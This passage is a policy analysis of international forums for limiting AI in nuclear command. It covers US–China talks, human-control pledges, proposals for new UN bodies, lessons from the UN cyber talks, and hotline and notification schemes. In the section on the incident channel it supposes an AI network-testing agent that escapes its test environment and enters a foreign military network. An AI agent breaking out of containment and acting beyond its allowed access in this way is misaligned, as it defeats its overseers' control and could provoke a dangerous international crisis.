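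The official talks began a few days later in an unlikely setting for nuclear matters, the New York offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussion within consultations on economics and trade. The American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

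Xi then visited Washington. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of the visit. According to the Chinese account, AI "must be kept under human control". According to the American account, the two sides agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, nevertheless write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. These accounts are compatible if the governments agreed to create the channel but had not yet settled its terms.

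The Chinese phrase from September is broader than the one from Lima because it covers all AI, civilian as well as military. It is also weaker because it does not mention nuclear weapons or name any decision that a person must take.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he put it more narrowly in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions cover a nuclear launch by implication, since it is a major military operation. Neither clearly covers a computer that warns of an attack but does not launch weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who presses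 a button when prompted by software is involved.

A treasury secretary's remarks on television are a weak basis for a rule about nuclear war. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding will work.

By the end of 2026 the two governments were discussing both AI and nuclear risk, but in separate dialogues. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent described the AI dialogue as covering the assessment of advanced models before release and human oversight of them. The founding declaration of the nuclear dialogue, which the two presidents agreed with Russia in Shenzhen, does not mention AI. Neither dialogue might cover software in a nuclear warning centre, because treasury officials could regard it as a military matter and nuclear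 negotiators could regard it as a technology one.

### Could the incident channel help in a nuclear crisis?

The channel is the most practical result of these talks. If an American AI agent built to test computer networks escaped its test environment and got into a Chinese military network that also carries nuclear orders, Chinese officers would see an intrusion from the United States and have to consider whether it was the first step of an attack. A quick American message explaining the accident and how to shut the agent out could be more useful than any declaration.

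But the Americans would first have to know what their agent had done, and the Chinese would have to believe them, even though a government planning a real attack would send the same message. Each side is more likely to believe the other if they have already used the channel for small incidents and found each other's reports accurate, which is a good argument for a low reporting threshold.

A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Public statements had still not explained who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If treasury officials run it, they will need a fast way to reach the people who watch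 for missiles.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an older model for the nuclear part. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in circumstances that could lead to nuclear war. China and the United States could copy this rule into the terms of their channel without having to define AI, because it applies whether a person, a virus or an AI agent caused the interference.

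### Fast promises that nobody can check

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues for working outside traditional arms control because three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions are unlikely to rebuild the Cold War treaties. Concern about AI has also given governments a new reason to talk. The paper suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than those on most other AI or nuclear subjects. This is the starting idea of a new research project and not yet a finding, but the history of the human-control promise gives it some support.

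By early 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some statement in favour of human control, counting India, whose foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Only some of these statements came out of informal settings. Pakistan first made the promise in Seoul and China in Lima, while the United Kingdom did so in a national strategy in June 2022. France and the United States first made it in the 2022 working paper for the NPT, and Russia and India in statements to the United Nations. The formal bodies have done worse at producing agreed texts. None of the nine voted for the General Assembly's resolution on the subject, and the president of the NPT conference dropped human control from the draft. Trump's government may accept only an informal arrangement. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global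 rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Informal promises can also change what armed forces do. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. The two sides retired or stored thousands of weapons, and negotiating an equivalent treaty would have taken years. But nobody inspected the results, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

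The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions is more like one from 1994, when the United States and Russia said they would stop aiming their missiles at each other, because outsiders cannot check it. In 1994, neither country could check the other's computers, and crews could reload the old targets within minutes. That pledge was a friendly gesture that probably did no harm, but generals could not rely on it in their planning.

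It is also hard to find a case in which a recent pledge changed a state's plans. Lonergan therefore treats the US–China arrangements not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Although inspections matter less by that standard, definitions matter just as much, because if China and the United States mean different things by "human control", the pledge could give each of them false confidence about the other.

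The principle has survived changes of government better than the forums have. The United States endorsed the Seoul text under Biden but not the Spanish one under Trump, so REAIM lost its most powerful supporter with one election. Yet the Trump administration kept the promise itself, and Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026. The principle requires these governments to give up almost nothing, which helps to explain both why it has lasted and why it may not restrain them much. An informal promise not to hunt missile submarines with AI would be a harder test of whether pledges last, because a successor could withdraw it in a single speech.

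### The four formats against the six tests

| Test | Political Declaration | REAIM | CEND | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 58 states by late 2024, four of them nuclear-armed | 85 attended in 2026; 45 endorsed, three of them nuclear-armed | More than 40, including India, Israel and Pakistan | Two |
| Mandate | Military AI | Military AI | Nuclear disarmament and risk | Whatever the leaders choose |
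| Decision rule | Each state endorses or not | Each state endorses or not | No binding decisions | Both must agree |
| Secrets | Little room for them | Very little, with companies and campaigners present | Some frankness, off the record | The most room of the four |
| Possible text | Voluntary practices | Voluntary principles | Discussion papers | Press statements, or a bilateral agreement |
| Checking | None | None | None | None so far |

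The main advantage of REAIM and the US-led declaration is that no state can block a text for the others. Iran therefore could not have stopped the Seoul sentence the way it helped to stop the NPT document. The disadvantage is that the states most in need of a rule can stay out. Russia has not endorsed the Political Declaration or any REAIM text, although it has the largest nuclear arsenal and the best-known autonomous nuclear weapon.

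CEND has the most useful membership for South Asia, and its subject is nuclear weapons, so nobody would have to argue that AI in early warning belongs there. India and Pakistan could explain to each other what they mean by human control without signing anything. This depends on somebody convening the discussion and both countries wanting to attend.

The US–China talks are the best of the four for discussing warning systems confidentially. They are also the only ones that could quickly produce working arrangements between rivals, such as a staffed channel with agreed thresholds. But two countries' promises do not bind the other seven nuclear-armed states. The dialogue agreed in Shenzhen would at least bring in Russia, and the three presidents could add AI to its agenda without anyone else's approval.

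## A dedicated forum or the existing ones

At the end of 2026, governments were discussing nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, cyber attacks and AI in separate bodies, none of which had both the right members and the right subject. An obvious response is to create a new body that covers AI and nuclear weapons together. Proposals for such a body differ considerably, and its design determines whose agreement is needed.

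### Four possible designs

| Design | Who would convene it | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert group | The Secretary-General, at the General Assembly's request | A majority in the Assembly; the chosen states must then send experts |
| Open-ended working group | The General Assembly | A majority in the Assembly |
| Standing meeting of the nine nuclear-armed states | One or more of the nine | All nine |
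| Contact group grown from informal talks | Any willing governments | Only those that join |

A UN expert group is small, usually 15 to 25 states. The Secretary-General picks them with regional balance in mind, and the P5 traditionally get seats. The experts meet in private for a year or two and try to agree on a report. (The GGE on LAWS has a similar name, but any CCW party can attend it.) An encouraging precedent is the expert group proposed by Norway that discussed how to verify nuclear disarmament in 2018 and 2019. The P5, India and Pakistan all took part, and the group agreed on a report.

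An open-ended working group admits every UN member. One on nuclear disarmament met in 2016, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states came. The attending states voted 68 to 22 to recommend negotiations on a ban, and those negotiations produced the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Nuclear-armed governments would probably remember this if the General Assembly set up an open-ended group on AI in nuclear command.

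Russia would probably object least to a meeting of the nine nuclear-armed states, since it told the First Committee in 2025 that such talks belong mainly among states with nuclear weapons. But Israel could not accept an invitation addressed to nuclear-armed states, and many NPT members would see an invitation to North Korea as a reward. The convener could instead invite every state that operates long-range missiles or missile-warning radars. Israel could then attend without admitting that it has nuclear weapons, but Japan and South Korea would also qualify, so the meeting would no longer be limited to the nine.

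A contact group would consist of governments that already talk informally and decide to continue on a firmer basis. In their March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues point to a possible model, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014 and which brings together 30 countries and the European Union. Its nuclear-armed and non-nuclear members have worked on verification without sharing weapon secrets. Such a group is easy to start because unwilling states stay out, but China and Russia never became full partners in this one.

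The Assembly could also hold a three-day exchange on nuclear command, modelled on the June 2026 exchange on military AI. For that exchange, it asked for three days of meetings and a written factual summary, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Participants did not have to agree on a text. Another such exchange would be easy to arrange, but it would not require governments to resolve anything.

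### What a new forum could add

Suppose a hacker alters the data from a warning satellite, and an AI model then reports a missile launch. UN talks on cyber security cover the hacking, other UN talks cover threats to satellites, and the NPT review process covers nuclear weapons, but no existing body has the job of examining the whole incident.

The best reason for a dedicated forum is that it could connect existing talks on new technology, military AI and nuclear weapons, as Su and colleagues suggested. An officer from a warning centre could ask a satellite engineer how long it takes to notice altered data, and the engineer could ask how many minutes the officer has. If noticing takes an hour and the officer has only minutes, the officer needs a second source of information. Both would learn this without discussing anyone's actual system.

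The founders of a dedicated forum could also choose its mandate and members to suit the problem. They would not have to argue that a warning computer is a conventional weapon, as they would in the CCW, or wait for the parties to the NPT to settle their differences over Iran.

### Rand's argument about the older forums

Many delegates at the NPT preparatory meeting of July 2024 wanted to talk about AI. Some hoped that a shared worry about it would revive diplomacy that had stalled on nearly everything else. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Lindsay Rand (2024) warned that these discussions could instead deepen the stalemate.

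Rand's main concern is "issue linkage", in which a government refuses to settle one subject until it gets something on another. For example, a state might say it needs fast, AI-assisted decisions because its rival's missiles could destroy its forces on the ground. It would then discuss its command system only if the rival gave up some of those missiles. The rival would refuse, leaving the disputes over missiles and AI both unresolved. Russia had already refused arms control talks with the United States, saying it could not separate them from the war in Ukraine.

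Rand wanted governments to discuss AI in new, dedicated forums modelled on the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). AI specialists would attend alongside diplomats. They would begin with narrow technical subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images when verifying an agreement, because nuclear command is too contentious and vague to discuss first. They could later take the results to the NPT meetings and the P5 process.

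Six months later, a policy brief from the European Leadership Network (2025) recommended nearly the opposite. It proposed that the European Union lead discussions at the REAIM summits and bring AI into the NPT framework. This approach has the advantage of not requiring a new forum. But in 2026 the REAIM text left out nuclear weapons, and the president of the NPT conference removed the reference to human control from the draft.

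The NPT conference showed, as Rand feared, that a text on AI can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Rand also feared that including AI would make agreement on other subjects harder, but there is no sign that the AI paragraph did so.

Russia refuses to separate AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability, as Rand predicted. This also complicates Rand's remedy, a dedicated forum, because it would require that separation. Russia could still insist on linking the issues in a new forum.

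The GGE on LAWS is also a discouraging model in one respect, since it first met in 2017 and took until September 2026 to agree on what a LAWS is. Rand knew that definitions were a problem, so the proposed forum would start with narrower terms. Satellite images are easier to define than human control, but experts could spend years on them and never get to the warning centres.

### Objections to a new forum

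Low trust is the hardest objection to answer, because a forum lets rivals talk without giving them a reason to believe each other. The verification problems described in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* would be the same in a new forum as in an old one. The objection is strong if the forum's purpose is a treaty limiting software, but weaker if the purpose is to agree on what "human control" means, because agreeing on a definition doesn't require inspections.

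In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues add that states have no common technological baseline, since they differ greatly in how much military AI they have and how far they have integrated it. A testing standard that is routine for the United States might be out of reach for Pakistan, which could suspect that the Americans wrote it to keep others behind. Access to the models themselves may be less unequal. According to Su and colleagues' March paper, the Chinese military took a model published by the American company Meta and adapted it for intelligence analysis in 2024. States may differ more in their ability to test models, which takes data, money and people who understand both AI and nuclear operations.

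Secrecy would limit what the experts could say, and perhaps what they knew. Only a few people inside any government understand how its nuclear command works, so a diplomat might be unable to answer a question even with permission. The experts could avoid this problem by discussing an imaginary country. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of a nuclear warhead using two invented states, and Norway played the one with nuclear weapons. Experts could do the same with an invented warning system and see where they disagree about who controls it.

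The worry about status applies mostly to a meeting of the nine nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan sat in the expert group on verification as ordinary members, without anyone having to call them nuclear-weapon states. North Korea would be hard to include in any small group, because the Secretary-General would be unlikely to choose it and other members might object if he did.

Cost carries some political weight as an objection to a new forum, even though the nine nuclear-armed states spend so much on the weapons. Mexico promised that resolution 80/23 would cost nothing and create no new process, presumably to win votes. Small foreign ministries also have few people to send, and the same diplomat may already cover the CCW, the Conference on Disarmament and the cyber talks.

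A new forum could also give governments an excuse to do nothing elsewhere. Russia has argued against taking the issue of autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Similarly, the P5 could tell other states at the 2031 NPT conference to wait for an expert group's report on AI. A fixed end date, which UN expert groups normally have, would help limit the delay.

Some non-nuclear states might also oppose the forum because they distrust talks on risk reduction. Su and colleagues suggest doing some of the preparatory work under another heading, but this would help only if the forum also gave these states something they wanted.

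### SIPRI's two positions

Two papers by Su and colleagues, both published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), appear to disagree. In March 2025, Su and two colleagues wrote that a standalone platform could "ultimately" be "a valuable step forwards". In October, they called creating a dedicated forum "not realistic". All three wrote the October report together with Lora Saalman, so a new team does not explain the change.

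Much of the disagreement is a matter of timing. The March paper described an eventual goal, while the October paper addressed what governments could do under present conditions, citing poor relations among nuclear-armed states and the differences in technology. The October paper still expressed hope that informal talks at REAIM and CEND would lead to more focused ones, perhaps among the P5, and eventually to a UN expert group or open-ended working group.

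The March and October papers still differ on how progress would happen. In the March paper, the new platform would help connect separate discussions and produce a common understanding, while in the October paper governments would need to build more of that understanding first. The October order is more cautious, but it depends on existing forums that have become less reliable. REAIM has lost American support and dropped its sentence on nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether CEND still meets. Bilateral talks, which the October paper also favoured, have done better, at least between China and the United States.

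The October paper also suggested options between informal talks and a full forum. Human control in nuclear settings could be discussed separately from LAWS, and a UN study could ask states which risks they consider most urgent. The General Assembly could order such a study by majority vote. "Not realistic" is therefore best read as a judgement on a body that would govern AI in nuclear forces, which leaves open a modest body that collects views and clarifies terms.

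### Proposals from the Rome assembly

*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, met near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026. They adopted the Rome Declaration, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews.

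The participants called for research and dialogue on "new institutional pathways" for governing AI but did not propose a forum for the treaty. The treaty would have to define "reckless" with a list of forbidden designs, such as a direct link from warning software to a launch system, because no government considers its own use of AI reckless. An expert group could draft that list before any treaty talks began.

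Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, made the most definite proposal for a forum in a speech to the assembly, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Kimball called on nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools in their command systems and their safeguards, and to discuss with the group whether further limits were necessary.

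Kimball presents the standing expert group as building on resolution 80/23, but it would go much further. The resolution asks states to publish policies and sends the subject to existing bodies. A standing group would be a new body, and unlike an ordinary UN expert group, it would not disband after its report. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the milder resolution. The Assembly could probably still create the group, but it could not make those states report to it. If some did report, the experts could ask follow-up questions, which no one can now do about a paragraph in a national report.

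Kimball did not want governments to wait for this, and used the speech to call for immediate talks between the United States and Russia and between the United States and China. Kimball also warned that a vague American offer of talks among all five NPT nuclear-weapon states could become "a formula for further inaction on disarmament".

Nikita Gryazin replied to the declaration later that month in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Gryazin thought that a treaty deserved serious consideration but would take years, and that governments should first update the tools they have. They could test their hotlines, add AI incidents to crisis procedures, and put AI-generated warning assessments on the agenda of the P5 process.

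Gryazin also suggested using the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under its Vienna Document, states exchange military information and announce large exercises. They could also announce exercises with autonomous systems. But Russia stopped supplying its annual military data under the document in 2023. A hotline would be easier to update quickly, because two governments can test one without reviving a whole system of European security.

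### The precedent of the UN cyber talks

Like AI in nuclear command today, cyber security was once new, secret, badly defined and a field of rivalry between the major powers. The UN now has a permanent body for it, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six expert groups and two open-ended working groups that preceded it.

| Years | Format | Result |
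|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | First expert group | No agreed report |
| 2009–17 | Four more expert groups | Agreed reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, but not in 2017 |
| 2019–21 | Sixth expert group and first open-ended group, side by side | Agreed reports from both |
| 2021–25 | Second open-ended group | Agreement in July 2025 on a permanent mechanism |
| 2026 | Global Mechanism | First full session in July |

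The expert groups achieved more than one might expect. In 2013 the members agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 they agreed on eleven voluntary norms, one of which asks states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. The 2015 group's twenty members included seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except India and North Korea. This is good evidence that these governments can discuss a sensitive technology in one small group.

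In 2018 Russia proposed an open-ended working group, and the United States proposed another expert group. Each voted against the other's proposal, but the General Assembly created both groups and the two countries took part in both. They evidently preferred attending a forum they had opposed to letting the other side shape the results. Nuclear-armed states might likewise join a group on AI that they had opposed, although they stayed away in 2016.

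With a larger membership, long statements on a broad agenda left little time for technical detail, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The Global Mechanism therefore has two smaller thematic groups, which UNODA lists as meeting from 7 December 2026. The Mechanism is a subsidiary of the General Assembly, which can outvote objectors, but it takes all its own decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. A permanent body can thus still give its members the veto that its founders might have hoped to avoid.

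The talks may also have done little to restrain anyone. In December 2015, months after the experts agreed on the norm about infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the work on norms. By October 2026, only 37 states had published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, 2026). NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia was still asking for legally binding agreements at the July session.

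Russia's role is the biggest difference between the two subjects. Russia first brought cyber security to the General Assembly in 1998 and kept pressing for talks, while no nuclear-armed state has sponsored a UN forum on AI in nuclear command. Every country also has computers open to attack, so all of them had something to report in the cyber talks. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and if none of them took part, the rest could do little more than repeat their concerns.

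The cyber talks were also slow. The first expert group met in 2004, but no group agreed on a report until 2010. The Assembly's next regular chance to create a group on AI in nuclear command is in autumn 2027, so the experts could probably start in 2028. At the pace of the cyber talks, they would agree on their first report in 2034. The expert group on disarmament verification finished in two years, but its members were discussing inspections of weapons that their governments had no immediate plans to give up, whereas armed forces are already buying AI.

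## Which forum suits which measure: four proposals compared

No forum is best for every limit on AI near nuclear weapons. A promise about launch decisions needs different members from a ban on a torpedo, and would require them to reveal less than the ban would. The table compares the existing forums and a possible new UN expert group.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states, of nine | Mandate | Decision rule | Room for secrets | Possible text | Checking |
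|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | 5 | Any nuclear matter | Consensus of five | Good | Political statements, glossary | None |
| NPT review process | 5 | The treaty and nuclear risk | Consensus in practice | Very little | Political final document | National reports |
| CCW | 8 | Conventional weapons | Consensus | Very little | Binding protocol | No inspectors |
| General Assembly | 9 | Any question of peace and security | Majority | None | Non-binding resolution; can open a treaty for signature | Can request reports |
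| Conference on Disarmament | 9 | Includes preventing nuclear war | Consensus | Some | Treaty | Its treaties can create inspectors |
| Political Declaration | 4 | Military AI | Each state endorses or not | Little | Voluntary practices | None |
| REAIM | 3 endorsed the 2026 text | Military AI | Each state endorses or not | Very little | Voluntary principles | None |
| CEND | At least 4 | Nuclear disarmament and risk | No binding decisions | Some | Discussion papers | None |
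| US–China talks | 2 | Whatever the leaders choose | Both must agree | Good | Press statements or an agreement | None so far |
| China–Russia–US dialogue | 3 | Nuclear risk and proliferation | All three must agree | Probably good | Not yet known | None so far |
| New UN expert group | 7 in two earlier groups | Set by the Assembly | Consensus | Some | Report | None |

The NPT figure leaves out North Korea, and the CEND figure counts only India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States.

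None of the nine nuclear-armed states has voted for a text on AI in nuclear command, even in the two bodies that include all of them. None of the forums can inspect software, and none has agreed on what officers in a warning centre must do for a human to be in control.

The forums differ most in what happens when a state objects. None of them binds the objector, but a majority vote or a voluntary summit still gives the other states a text they can cite, while under a consensus rule one objection blocks the text.

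The next table matches four measures to these forums.

| Measure | Who must join | Secrets needed | Can anyone check? | Where it could start | Who could adopt it | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control declaration | All nine | None | No | General Assembly | Each of the nine, in matching words | North Korea, or a dispute over early warning |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems | Russia and the United States, then China | Some, about vehicles | Partly | China–Russia–US dialogue | Those three, in a treaty open to others | Russia |
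| Hotline and notifications | Each pair of rivals | Little | Partly, afterwards | US–China talks | Each pair; later a wider group | A government that does not answer |
| Testing standards for early warning | Any state that uses AI there | Little for the method, a great deal for the results | Only inside each state | Allies, or a UN expert group | Each government | Military secrecy |

### A human-control declaration by all nine

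Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already made some statement in favour of human control. A common declaration would also need Israel and North Korea, and all nine would have to agree on the same wording.

Israel could sign a text that did not imply that it has nuclear weapons. One example is "no state should let a machine decide to use a nuclear weapon", which any government can say whether or not it has such weapons.

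North Korea is a harder case. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, but doesn't specify whether officers or a machine would carry it out. If officers would, North Korea could sign without changing anything, but if a machine would, signing would mean giving up a threat meant to deter anyone from trying to kill Kim Jong Un.

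Russia's Perimeter, a Cold War system, raises a similar question. By most accounts it can pass on launch authority when sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership is lost, but it leaves the last step to officers in a bunker. Both countries would probably reject a declaration that forbade standing orders of this kind.

Governments could sign the declaration without revealing secrets. Nobody could check whether they kept to it, though this matters less than it would for other promises.

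The General Assembly is the easiest place to start because no single state can keep the subject off the agenda, and some governments are still pressing the issue. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports that Mexico's foreign minister in November described an international initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. At a conference in early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of nuclear weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

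However, the nine nuclear-armed states are unlikely to accept the Assembly's existing text. RSIS reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the 2025 resolution because it did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan thought that it missed risks outside command systems and overlooked differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose. These states mostly objected to what the resolution added to the principle, so a single sentence stating only the principle would avoid their objections. But it would not cover early warning, where the danger is greater.

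Nine separate national statements in matching words would be the simplest form of adoption, because they avoid the dispute over who counts as a nuclear power. No other government would have to endorse the promise of human control. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states said privately that they feared such an endorsement might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the United States dropped the sentence on human control from its Political Declaration in 2023.

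The attempt would most likely fail over wording. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have promised human control over actions that inform a decision, but China and Russia have not. China and Russia may refuse to sign a text that includes "informing", and a text without it would be weaker than the other three states' own policy.

### A ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems

A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can travel or wait for many hours would achieve little without Russia, which has developed the only two well-known examples. The United States would also have to join, because Russia is unlikely to give up Poseidon without getting something in return. China should be in the talks early. Su and colleagues describe reports that it is developing an "Underwater Great Wall", in which uncrewed submarines would work with crewed vessels at chokepoints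 and ram targets. Nobody reports that these submarines would carry nuclear weapons, but a ban covering all dual-capable vehicles could affect them. Most of the other nuclear-armed states would give up little under a narrow ban.

Navies would have to show inspectors the vehicles but not their software. The United States and Russia accepted comparable inspections of missiles and bombers for decades.

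The CCW cannot take up such a ban, because the warhead puts these vehicles outside its scope. The P5 process has the right members and could issue a joint promise not to deploy them. A treaty with inspections would best start from the dialogue that China, Russia and the United States agreed to in Shenzhen, or from talks between Russia and the United States on a successor to New START. New START allowed either side to raise "new kinds" of strategic weapons in its joint commission. Russia maintained that Poseidon was outside the treaty, so a successor would have to name such vehicles.

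The Seabed Treaty of 1971 shows how a larger group can widen a ban that a small group started. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted a ban on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor and took it to the Geneva disarmament committee, where other states secured changes. The General Assembly then endorsed the revised text. China, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the treaty today, but it does not solve the Poseidon problem because the United States interpreted it as allowing submersible vehicles to rest on the seabed.

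The comparison also makes the new ban look rather more achievable than it is. In 1971 neither superpower had much use for nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed, whereas Russia has built a submarine to carry Poseidon. Moving the talks would not remove this obstacle, because Russia could refuse in any forum. The ban would have the best chance as part of a larger bargain that also dealt with American missile defences.

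### A hotline and notification scheme for AI-related incidents

Under such a scheme, states would send urgent messages to explain accidents, such as an AI agent getting into a foreign military network. They would also give advance notice of planned activities that another state might misread, such as a test of a long-range autonomous submarine. Cold War governments set precedents for both kinds of message.

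#### The Moscow–Washington link of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. On 12 December, the United States proposed a direct link between the two governments in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, a predecessor of the Conference on Disarmament, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. A 1958 proposal for such a link had failed. The two governments signed an agreement to set up the link in June 1963.

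The link was a pair of teleprinters, and each side wrote in its own language. Text gave the recipients time to translate and think. It has another advantage now that impostors can use AI to imitate a leader's voice or face. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts AI-generated audio and video among the new dangers to crisis communication. A written message still needs authentication, but officers can check a code more reliably than a voice.

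In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a similar link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues propose bilateral communication lines for military operations that use AI, and think they could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan.

The case for a line there is strong. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. The two countries already had a military hotline and a 2005 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The agreement didn't cover this launch, because BrahMos is a cruise missile and the launch was not a test. A useful scheme would cover any unexplained missile, drone or intrusion, whether or not AI caused it.

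#### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement required crews to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions when operating nearby, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, which let them deal with complaints before politicians became involved.

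Su and colleagues suggest rules of this kind for military AI as an alternative to blanket bans. For example, states could keep uncrewed submarines a set distance from vessels that carry nuclear missiles. But the 1972 rules depend on a captain who can see and answer a signal. An uncrewed vessel would need a named operator whom the other navy could reach, and that operator may be unable to contact the vessel while it is underwater.

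A 1989 Soviet–American agreement is more relevant to nuclear command because it covers dangerous military activities, including interfering with command and control networks in ways that could harm the other side's forces or equipment. China and Russia could each use its wording with the United States to address AI agents that enter military networks.

A voluntary code from 2014, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined, also covers encounters at sea. It would be a convenient place to add procedures for uncrewed vessels, but it does not cover cyber incidents, and India and Pakistan have no equivalent.

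#### The Hague Code of Conduct

States that join the Hague Code of Conduct, created in 2002, promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The code has 145 members, among them France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

In August 2026, 41 governments called in the Conference on Disarmament for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range missiles and space rockets. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs published their statement as *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Each notice should give the general class of missile and the launch period, area and direction. The signatories complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed standard practice, but did not say whose tests. France, the United Kingdom and the United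 States were the only nuclear-armed states to sign.

Such a notice reveals very little, because other states' satellites and radars will detect the launch anyway. Governments could use almost the same form for tests of autonomous vehicles and for large exercises in which AI controls weapons, listing the type of vehicle, the area, the dates and a telephone number for the operator. The form would not work for accidents, because they can't be announced a day in advance.

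#### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) points out that most hotlines connect two governments, while a nuclear crisis would probably involve several. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. The European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy magazine* mentions nearly a dozen existing hotlines and notes that some nuclear-armed states have no link at any level.

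CATALINK is the Institute for Security and Technology's proposal for one network that all the leaders could use. According to the institute's *About CATALINK*, each leader would have a "Puck", a simple device that sends text messages within minutes, and a component called the "Broker" would choose each message's route. The designs would be open source so that Chinese and American engineers could both examine them for hidden access. An earlier workshop report, the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance*, describes the aim as "radical simplicity", with as few parts as possible, and says the system would add to existing hotlines without replacing them.

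Open designs are a good answer to suspicion about the equipment, and a device with few parts is easier to examine. But hotlines also fail when leaders choose not to answer. In 2019, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the Indian prime minister did not take a call from Pakistan's prime minister. A better device would not have helped then, or when China declined the American call about the balloon, but it might help in a war that had cut the ordinary lines. As of July 2026, CATALINK was still a blueprint.

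#### Matching the scheme to a forum

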